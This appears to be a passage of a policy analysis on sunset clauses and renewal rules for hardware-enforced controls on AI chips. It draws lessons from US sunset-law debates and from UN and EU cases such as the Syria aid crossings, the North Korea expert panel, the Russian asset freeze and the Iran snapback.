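Romer and Rosenthal applied their model to a bill before Congress in the 1970s that would have made federal programmes expire unless Congress reauthorised them at least every five years. They warned that the bill could strengthen the agencies it was supposed to restrain. If most members of Congress were unwilling to let a programme end, the agency that drafted its budget could ask for more money, because the alternative was no funding at all. For important programmes, Romer and Rosenthal recommended a fallback budget above zero.

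Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, uses American tax law to argue against sunset clauses. In the early 1990s fewer than two dozen federal tax provisions had end dates. By 2010 a congressional list of those due to expire before the end of 2020 had 251 entries. Kysar argues that each date gives legislators another chance to collect campaign contributions and other favours from the companies that benefit. One lobbyist she quotes tells clients that a permanent extension is unlikely, wins them a one-year extension and keeps them paying. A member of Congress, asked why the provisions weren't permanent, answered, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" By then Congress had been renewing the research tax credit for nearly three decades.

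George Yin, a law professor who favours temporary laws, replied that legislators can make the same threat against a permanent law by proposing to repeal it. He adds that they will always have other legislation to sell, so they gain nothing by holding some back. Kysar answers that letting a law lapse takes no action, while repeal must pass both houses and get the president's signature, so the threat of a lapse is much easier to believe. She also doubts that any legislator has an endless supply of rich groups with something to ask for.

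Her first answer applies directly to approvers, who only have to do nothing. Other parts of her argument apply less well. She relies partly on limits to campaign contributions, which make many small payments worth more than one large one, but no such limit would stop an approver from demanding a large concession all at once. Her evidence that the threats work is also mostly anecdotal. Finally, her objection to temporary laws is weaker for emergencies and experiments, which is how many governments would see a first rule on AI chips.

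The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because their examples involve different kinds of rules. Kysar's main examples are tax breaks, whose holders lose a benefit at expiry and will pay to keep it, as a chip owner would under default to lock. Gersen's best cases are restrictions adopted in response to a new risk. When one expires, the people it restricted are free again, as under default to release. On this reading, an expiry date limits power when it ends a restriction and moves power to the renewers when it ends a permission. The bargaining model qualifies this, since even default to release gives leverage over any state that wants the rule to continue.

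Evidence from the US states concerns restrictions and fits the first half of this. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by a think tank that supports such laws, reports gains mainly where the threat of expiry is credible and legislators must actively choose to renew. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* describes the gains as a one-time clear-out of old rules, with no lasting increase in growth. Neither result helps approvers who want routine, painless renewals. An expiry date puts pressure on people only if they doubt that the renewal will be signed, and that doubt makes the threat of refusal serious.

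Expiry dates may also fail to end rules. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) traces a large subsidy that American legislators adopted as a local fix for a temporary problem, but which grew in scope and size and became extremely difficult to repeal. A ruleset could acquire dependants in the same way, such as inspectors, firms that sell compliance software, and developers who benefit when the rules keep out weaker rivals.

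### An approver whose own chips are free

Under default to lock, a state that refuses to renew also stops its own data centres, so carrying out a threat to refuse would harm it too. But a state that had secretly freed its own chips, the case that Aarne and Petrie worry about, could lock everyone else's without harming itself.

A majority extension removes this option, since the freed state would need two allies. But new rulesets still need every signature, so the freed state can block any change to the rules while the others remain bound by them, a possibility Aarne and Petrie also raise. Suppose the other four discover the cheating and want to loosen the rules to catch up. Under a lock, they can either keep extending a ruleset that restrains only them or let their own chips stop. Under default to release, if three of them refuse to extend, the rule ends for everybody when the term does.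 With a 90-day term, the cheating state would keep its advantage for at most about three months after being discovered.

This is the clearest case for release as a safeguard between states, and it exists only because the chips become free on the expiry date without anyone's permission. The drawback is the race described earlier, which would then begin on a known day.

Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure could make shared rulesets unacceptable to many key states. This is one reason they consider agreements that rely on verification alone potentially more stable. Under such an agreement, a state that catches its rival cheating can drop its own restraint at once, without having to break into its own chips. The fear of a one-sided failure could also create suspicion in honest disagreements, since a state that refused to sign for ordinary reasons would look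 much like one that no longer needed the signature.

They also set out the opposite view, that a veto over the whole industry might be desirable. AI development would then go ahead only with the consent of all the major stakeholders. They think one could justify this if AI's effects are global and may threaten humanity's existence. Approvers might use their veto to insist on more safety or a fairer distribution of the benefits.

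This argument supports a veto over the development of more dangerous models, but gives little support for a power to cut off services that people already depend on. Aarne and Petrie think a veto is most feasible if it covers only research chips. The argument also assumes that approvers refuse for good reasons, but a chip that receives too few signatures cannot detect whether they were withheld out of caution or as blackmail. Not everyone who bears the risk would have a veto, since smaller states would share a signature at best.

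### Ways to weaken the threat

Making extensions easy is the most direct remedy. In the bargaining model, the rule already in force then becomes the fallback. If ruleset 12 has a strictness of 7 and any approver can extend it, neither the state at 4 nor the state at 9 gains by threatening a lapse, and the rule stays at 7. But this gives a lasting advantage to whoever won the argument over ruleset 12. If one approver can always postpone the expiry date, nobody has to justify the rule any more, and the date mainly serves to make owners install updates. The approvers could allow only three extensions in a row, which would restore both the need for agreement about once a year and the opportunity for hold-up.

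A tolerable baseline follows Romer and Rosenthal's advice about budgets, but states would not find the same baseline tolerable. A state whose companies mostly run finished models would hardly notice if its chips fell back to approved workloads and small clusters. A state whose companies train frontier models would lose their most valuable activity, so the baseline would be almost as bad for it as a lock. The first state could then threaten the second with little to lose. Whoever writes the baseline also gains a power that no later expiry would remove, because the baseline, like the Oregon spending figures from 1916, would shape every negotiation for as long as the chips remained in use.

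Limits on future rules could prevent some kinds of abuse. A chip can check numbers, so its permanent logic could reject any ruleset that lowered the cap on training runs below 10^25 operations, lasted longer than 90 days, or reduced the number of signatures needed for the next ruleset. But it can't determine whether a rule is fair. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a technically precise ban on rules that favour or harm particular states. For example, a cap of 10^26 operations names no country but would restrict only the few countries with enough chips to exceed it.

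The limit would have to be part of that permanent logic, because Petrie and Aarne let updates change how the device accepts later updates. Even a permanent limit restricts only the contents of the rulesets that approvers sign, so a state could withhold its signature to extract concessions from the others without breaking it.

Fleet-wide renewal makes threats less selective, because an approver can refuse a rival a separate licence but can't withhold a shared file from that rival alone. Aarne and Petrie expect that if each government licensed the chips in its own territory, it would gain substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse. They describe a middle course in which a chip runs only if it can confirm that it is close enough to an authorised landmark server. The server's owner could decide where chips may run, but could not single out one device among several in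 the same place. A company could therefore not be cut off without its neighbours, though a whole country could still lose its server.

Even with fleet-wide renewal, a lock would harm some approvers more than others. If one state had 2% of the chips and another had 60%, the first would lose much less from a lock, so its threat to refuse renewal would be nearly as believable as one from a state that had freed its chips. The fleet-wide file also can't exclude missing chips. Adding a licence that any one of the five approvers can sign would exclude them only if all five refused, and a state that had hidden the chips would be one of the five and could sign for them itself.

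### The time authority as a hidden renewer

These thresholds all depend on the term ending on the date in the file. A chip reads the date from its clock, so whoever sets the clock can move the end of the term without signing any ruleset.

Suppose the chips take their time from a single time authority, and ruleset 12 ends on 30 June. If the authority keeps signing the date as 30 June throughout July, the ruleset stays in force, an extension that would have taken the approvers three signatures. If it signs 1 July in mid-May, the ruleset ends about six weeks early, although no approver has refused anything. The chips then stop if expiry locks them, or run without the ruleset's limits if expiry releases them. The authority can also decline to answer, which idles any chip that needs a fresh time before it will run.

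A sealed clock inside the chip's enclosure limits the first two powers, because the chip can reject any signed time that differs from its own by more than normal drift explains. Over a 90-day term, a good clock drifts by minutes and a poor one by most of a day. If the clock's battery runs out, the chip has little to compare the signed time with, and the authority can move the date much further.

If the approvers share the job of telling the chip the time, a threshold determines how many must collude, as it does with signatures. Suppose each of the five runs a time server and the chip sorts the reported times from earliest to latest. If the chip uses the third time, which is the median, three servers must report false times to delay the end of the term, and three must do so to bring it forward. If it uses the fourth, delaying the end takes four false reports but bringing it forward takes only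 two. In general, a chip that uses the kth earliest of n times lets any k servers extend the term and any n − k + 1 end it early. Designers who raise the threshold for extensions to four signatures should therefore also use the fourth time, because with the median, three approvers could still extend the term by reporting false times.

That holds only if all five answers arrive. A chip that requires all five will stop when one server stops responding. If it accepts any three and takes the median, the owner of the building can choose which three reach it. Under a lock, an owner could deliver two false answers and one true one, so two dishonest servers would be enough to keep an expired ruleset running.

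The most attractive way to abuse a time server is probably to stop replying, because a false time leaves a signed message that other states can use as evidence, while a server that doesn't reply may just be broken. If the server's operator can see where requests come from, it could also ignore requests from one country's data centres alone, which would give it the selective power that fleet-wide renewal was meant to remove. Sending requests through a relay run by another approver would hide their origin, but the relay's operator could then drop them, so owners would need a choice of several relays under different governments.

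## What happened when international bodies had to renew a control or lose it?

In theory, giving a control an expiry date should shift the advantage from those who want to keep the control to those who can do without it. Governments have set both open-ended and expiring terms for sanctions, an aid operation and a nuclear agreement.

Most of these cases come from the UN Security Council. A decision there needs nine of 15 votes, and fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) votes against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 member states.

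| Measure | If states did not act | Needed to change that | Who used the rule | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo on Iraq, 1990–2003 | Embargo continued | Council vote, no veto | United States and Britain | An embargo that outlasted its support |
| Aid crossings into Syria, 2014–2023 | Permission ended | Council vote, no veto | Russia, often with China | Fewer crossings, shorter terms, then none |
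| North Korea expert panel, 2009–2024 | Panel ended, sanctions continued | Council vote, no veto | Russia | An end to the panel's reports |
| EU freeze on Russian central bank assets, to December 2025 | Freeze ended | All 27 governments | Hungary, by threatening to refuse | Small concessions, until the others removed the date |
| Relief from UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | Relief ended 30 days after a complaint | Council vote, no veto | France, Germany and Britain | Sanctions that China, Russia and Iran do not recognise |

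### Embargoes with and without an end date

The UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, and set no end date. Resolution 687, of April 1991, allowed Iraqi exports to resume once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. It also committed the Council to review the ban on sales to Iraq every 60 days. These reviews gave opponents of the embargo little leverage, because lifting it required a decision that the United States or Britain could veto. France and Russia were pressing for relief by the late 1990s, but the embargo lasted until May 2003, two months after the American-led invasion.

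The embargo on Iraq had no expiry date, but the exemption that let the country sell oil to pay for food and medicine lasted about six months at a time. Supporters of relief therefore had to keep returning to the Security Council to renew it.

From 2000 the Council put end dates on several new measures. Its arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea ran for 12 months and lapsed in May 2001. It twice renewed a ban on uncertified diamonds from Sierra Leone, then let it lapse in June 2003. Opponents did not have to win a vote to end either measure. The comparison with Iraq is imperfect because both conflicts had ended by then, and the Council might have lifted the measures even if they had no end dates.

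### A permission that shrank

In July 2014, Security Council Resolution 2165 gave UN aid convoys permission for 180 days to enter Syria through four border crossings without the government's consent. The permission would end unless the Council renewed it, much as a chip's permission to compute does under default to lock. Russia was the Syrian government's ally and wanted aid to pass through Damascus, so it had much less to lose from a lapse than the states that wanted the convoys.

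For five years the Council renewed the mandate, usually for 12 months. Russia and China vetoed a renewal in December 2019, and a compromise in January 2020 cut the number of crossings from four to two and the term to six months. The Council cut the crossings to one in July 2020. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a 12-month renewal and obtained a six-month one. A year later Russia vetoed a nine-month extension, and the mandate ended. Syria's government announced within days that it would let the UN use the remaining crossing, so the convoys depended on the government's consent, as Russia had wanted.

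At each deadline, the other members accepted a smaller mandate because they thought the alternative was no mandate at all. This is the clearest support for the second prediction, and it fits the bargaining model from the previous section.

Twice, in 2020 and 2022, the Council missed the deadline by a day or two and renewed the mandate afterwards. Lorries can wait two days with little harm, but chips that lock at the deadline would lose two days of work unless they had a grace period, like the 72 hours suggested earlier.

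### Losing the inspectors but keeping the rule

The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel that monitored them expired unless the Council renewed it. The Council created the panel in 2009, with eight experts who analysed evidence for the sanctions committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. It renewed the panel 14 times. On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted for another year, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. Lederer (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, noted that Russia had agreed to earlier renewals and that the sanctions stayed in place.

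The 14 earlier renewals were poor evidence about the fifteenth because Russia's interests had changed. The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain accused it of trying to silence investigations into violations by North Korea and by Russia itself, which was seeking North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, *Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024).

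Russia and China had also asked for the sanctions themselves to come up for renewal every year, and the other members refused. As both predictions suggest, Russia could end the panel alone because the panel had an expiry date, but it could not end the sanctions alone because they had none.

After the panel ended, 11 states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own team in October 2024 to monitor the sanctions. The team can publish evidence, but it has no authority from the Council, and Russia has no reason to cooperate with it.

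### Abolishing the date

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets (NV, *EU freezes Russian central bank assets indefinitely*, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the freeze needed unanimous renewal every six months, and one veto could have forced the EU to return the money. Any one of the 27 member governments could therefore block renewal, as Russia could for the Syrian crossings.

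No government used it to end the freeze. In January 2025 Hungary held up the renewal of the EU's economic sanctions until the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued a statement about the security of energy supplies, a small concession for a measure of that size. Hungary's threat was less believable than Russia's in the Syrian case, because Hungary depended on the other members for much else and would have been blamed for returning the money.

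The danger grew when the EU planned a loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen Russian assets. A lender needs to know that its collateral will still be there in several years, and it can't be sure of that when the freeze has a six-month term. Belgium, which holds most of the assets, worried about the legal and financial risks, according to torre.news' *EU bypasses vetoes to freeze Russian assets indefinitely*. NV reported that officials hoped an open-ended freeze would reassure Belgium.

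On 12 December 2025, seven weeks before the next renewal was due, EU governments adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600*, which prohibits any transfer of the assets to the Russian central bank and has no end date. Its legal basis is Article 122(1) of an EU treaty, a clause for economic emergencies that requires only a qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population). Sanctions normally rest on foreign policy powers, which require unanimity.

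The regulation calls the ban temporary and lists three conditions for ending it:

- Russia has ended its war of aggression.
- Russia has paid Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction without economic harm to the EU.
- Russia's actions no longer pose a serious risk of severe difficulties to the EU's economy.

The Commission must review the ban by 31 December 2026 and every 12 months after that. If it finds that the conditions for ending the ban are met, it proposes an amendment to wind it down, and the governments vote on the proposal. As with the 60-day reviews of the Iraq embargo, the ban continues even if a review is late or inconclusive. Under the old rule, one government could have ended the freeze by refusing to renew it, but now even a large minority cannot end it, and the Commission can delay its end by not making a proposal.

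With this escape, the majority replaced a known political risk every six months with an uncertain legal one. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, calls the move a bold workaround that may bring legal challenges. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy, so the EU exceeded its powers by treating it as economic policy. It adds that this weakness could make the assets less reliable as security for the €90 billion loan to Ukraine that EU leaders had just agreed.

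### Reversing the default

In the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Western states would have had little confidence in an ordinary deal, because once the Council had ended the sanctions, Russia or China could veto their return. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, solved this by reversing the default. The process, known as snapback, appears in the full text within the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015):

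1. A state that is party to the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance by another.
2. If no Council member submits a draft resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
4. If it does not adopt the draft, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

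Any permanent member can therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions, rather than to block them as usual, by voting against continuing the relief. The old resolutions then take effect again without a new negotiation, much like a baseline ruleset already stored in a chip.

Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement's adoption day. The Council would then close the Iranian nuclear file, and France, Germany and Britain, known as the E3, would lose the power to bring the sanctions back. Bringing them back took 30 days, so the E3 had to notify the Council by about mid-September. They did so on 28 August.

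The deadline gave them leverage as well as a reason to hurry. Britain told the Council that Iran could have had an extension of the resolution if it had resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Iran did not take these steps. On 19 September the draft to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine votes in favour to pass, so it failed without a veto.

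The default still decided the outcome. Nine members opposed the relief, enough to pass new sanctions, but Russia and China could have vetoed those. Because the default was reversed, Russia and China needed nine votes to keep the relief, and only two other members supported them.

They then proposed a draft that would have extended the resolution by six months. It failed on 26 September by the same margin, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Each side had offered an extension on terms that the other would not accept.

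The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day, which was 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York. A United Nations briefing therefore gives the date as 27 September, whereas Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, expected the return on 28 September. Approvers of a chip ruleset would need to specify the time zone along with the date.

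### Had the date passed?

In a letter dated 18 October 2025, the ambassadors of China and Iran and the head of Russia's mission declared that Resolution 2231 had ended (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025). They argued that the E3 (France, Germany and the UK) had no standing to start the snapback, because they had stopped keeping their own commitments and had not exhausted the agreement's dispute procedure. If the snapback was invalid, paragraph 8 of the resolution ended all its provisions on schedule.

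The other side relies on paragraph 9, under which the resolution does not end that way if the old sanctions have already returned. Britain had argued in September that the process required only a notification from a party to the agreement.

A secure clock could not have settled the dispute, because both sides agreed on the date and on what should happen on 18 October if nothing had intervened. They disagreed about whether an earlier event had changed that outcome.

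The Council never resolved the dispute, and Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how it spread to other business. China and Russia blocked the Council's programme of work at the start of March because the United States had included a briefing by the committee that oversees the Iran sanctions. Russia then demanded a vote on the agenda, arguing that the item no longer existed. The agenda passed 11 to two, with two abstentions, because vetoes do not apply to procedural questions. The disagreement also kept the Council from choosing chairs for its subsidiary bodies, including ones unrelated to Iran.

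The sanctions committee decides by consensus, so China and Russia could block its decisions without ending the committee. In April 2026 they opposed American updates to the sanctions list and rejected the UN Secretariat's candidates for the expert panel that the snapback had revived. The panel therefore never had any members. Its fixed-term mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026 (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). On 17 September, 11 Security Council members voted to renew it, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the renewal (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

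Russia and China vetoed the panel's renewal even though they held that the snapback was invalid and the panel no longer existed. The veto had no effect if they were right, but it protected them if they were wrong by ending the panel.

The sanctions committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, so the same veto could not end it. Britain told the General Assembly on 1 October that the sanctions remained fully in force and bound every member state (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026)). The United States began seeking a new multilateral body to monitor them (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)). The US had also gone outside the Council after losing the North Korean panel.

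Most governments accepted the legal result the E3 wanted, but China and Russia did not, and the E3 got no inspectors. According to Britain, the IAEA still cannot verify the size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The snapback is only one possible reason, since Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war in June 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026.

### How often renewals fail

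Two of these measures came up for renewal often enough to count. The Council renewed the North Korea panel 14 times and failed once. It renewed the Syrian mandate ten times before the final failure, if the two short gaps count as renewals. That makes two failures in 26 decisions, or about 8%. If a ruleset with a 90-day term failed at the same rate, the chance of at least one lapse in a year would be

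1 − (24 ÷ 26)^4 ≈ 27%.

This estimate is probably too high. Both measures stand out because they lapsed, and the count omits measures that states always renewed, such as the EU's sanctions on Russia. A proper estimate would include every time-limited control, even those that never made the news. The risk may also depend on how long a measure has existed rather than on how many votes it needs, since Russia refused renewal because its interests had changed. The two measures lasted about 24 years in total and both lapsed, which would make the yearly risk about 8% however often they came up for renewal.

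Either estimate is far above the illustrative 1% per renewal used in the discussion of terms. A lapse every decade or so might be tolerable for an expert panel, but if chips lock by default, a lapse would stop every data centre under the rule. Allowing extension by majority vote, as in the basic flexHEG configuration, would have prevented both lapses, since 13 of the Council's 15 members voted for the final extension in each case.

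### Which prediction holds

The first prediction holds in every case where it applies. The Iraq embargo and the North Korean sanctions survived because no state could end them alone, and the same is now true of the restored Iran sanctions among the states that recognise them. But keeping a control in law did not ensure that states obeyed it. By 2000, several governments were sending flights to Baghdad despite American and British objections.

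The second prediction needs a qualification. An expiry date helped Russia greatly over Syria and North Korea, where refusing to renew had few consequences for it, but helped Hungary only slightly, because refusing would have had serious ones. The date also helped only while the other parties had no way around it. Once a majority of EU governments found a legal basis that did not need Hungary's consent, Hungary could no longer threaten the freeze on assets every six months, though it could still threaten the other sanctions. The monitoring team for North Korea was a weaker workaround, because the majority could replace the experts but not their mandate.

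The EU abolished its expiry date just when it was about to matter most. If a majority can rewrite an expiry rule, the rule protects the minority only until the majority cares enough to change it.

### When a chip keeps the deadline

In all these cases, officials, banks and customs officers had to carry out the decision. They could interpret the deadline, delay, or follow a new legal text that contradicted the old one. A chip only checks its clock and the signatures it has received, so the lessons for chips differ in several ways.

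The EU's workaround would be harder to repeat with chips. If the chips accept a new ruleset only with five signatures, a majority of three could not get around this by switching to another legal basis, because the chips would still require all five. The majority could succeed only if another key, such as the manufacturer's firmware key, could change the chips' behaviour. States that rely on an expiry date for protection would therefore need to know who controls that key, and whether the government of the manufacturer's country could order the manufacturer to sign.

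Quiet erosion, as in Iraq, would also be harder with rules enforced by chips, because an owner who stops believing in a rule still has to obey it or defeat the hardware. This strengthens a rule that deserves to last, but it also removes the usual way governments loosen a control that has outlived its purpose without formally ending it. It therefore matters more on chips that a rule ends by default unless it is renewed.

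Council members disagreed about one date for a year, but a chip would apply whichever reading its code implemented. The British reading of Resolution 2231 is easy to code because the chip would only have to check that a party had signed a notification. Under the Chinese and Russian reading, the chip would have to determine whether that party had kept its own promises, which is not easy to code. If designers want such objections to count, they have to give someone the power to rule on them, perhaps by requiring a second signature from an independent panel. Appointing that panel could be difficult, since the Council could not agree on any panel members for Iran. A state that lost the argument could not use procedural votes or block agendas to contest the result, and might try to break into its own chips or leave the agreement.

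The inspectors' mandate could still expire while the rules stayed in force, as happened with North Korea. The chips would continue to enforce the ruleset, but nobody with a mandate would check the chip registries or look for hidden data centres. States could avoid this by giving the inspection body no end date, or by ending its mandate on the same day as the ruleset, so that a state that refused to renew the inspectors would also lose the ruleset. Neither arrangement would work if appointments to the body required consensus, because a single state could block them.

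Designers could also copy the reversed default. Suppose the approvers raise the cap on training runs and the chip stores the old cap as a fallback. If any approver signs a complaint, the old cap returns after 30 days unless enough of the others sign to keep the new one. A single approver could then restore an earlier limit but could not stop the chips, so it would have much less to bargain with than under a lock. Approvers might agree to looser rules more readily if a rival could not veto the return to stricter ones.

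Banks and governments cannot avoid learning of a public notification in New York, but a chip's owner who liked the higher cap would keep the complaint from reaching the chip. The approvers would instead have to renew the higher cap at short intervals and stop renewing it when someone complained. This brings back an expiry date, but on the relief rather than the restriction. The approvers should also avoid ending the right to complain on a fixed day. The E3 had to use their power in 2025 or lose it, and a state in that position has a reason to complain even when it would rather wait.
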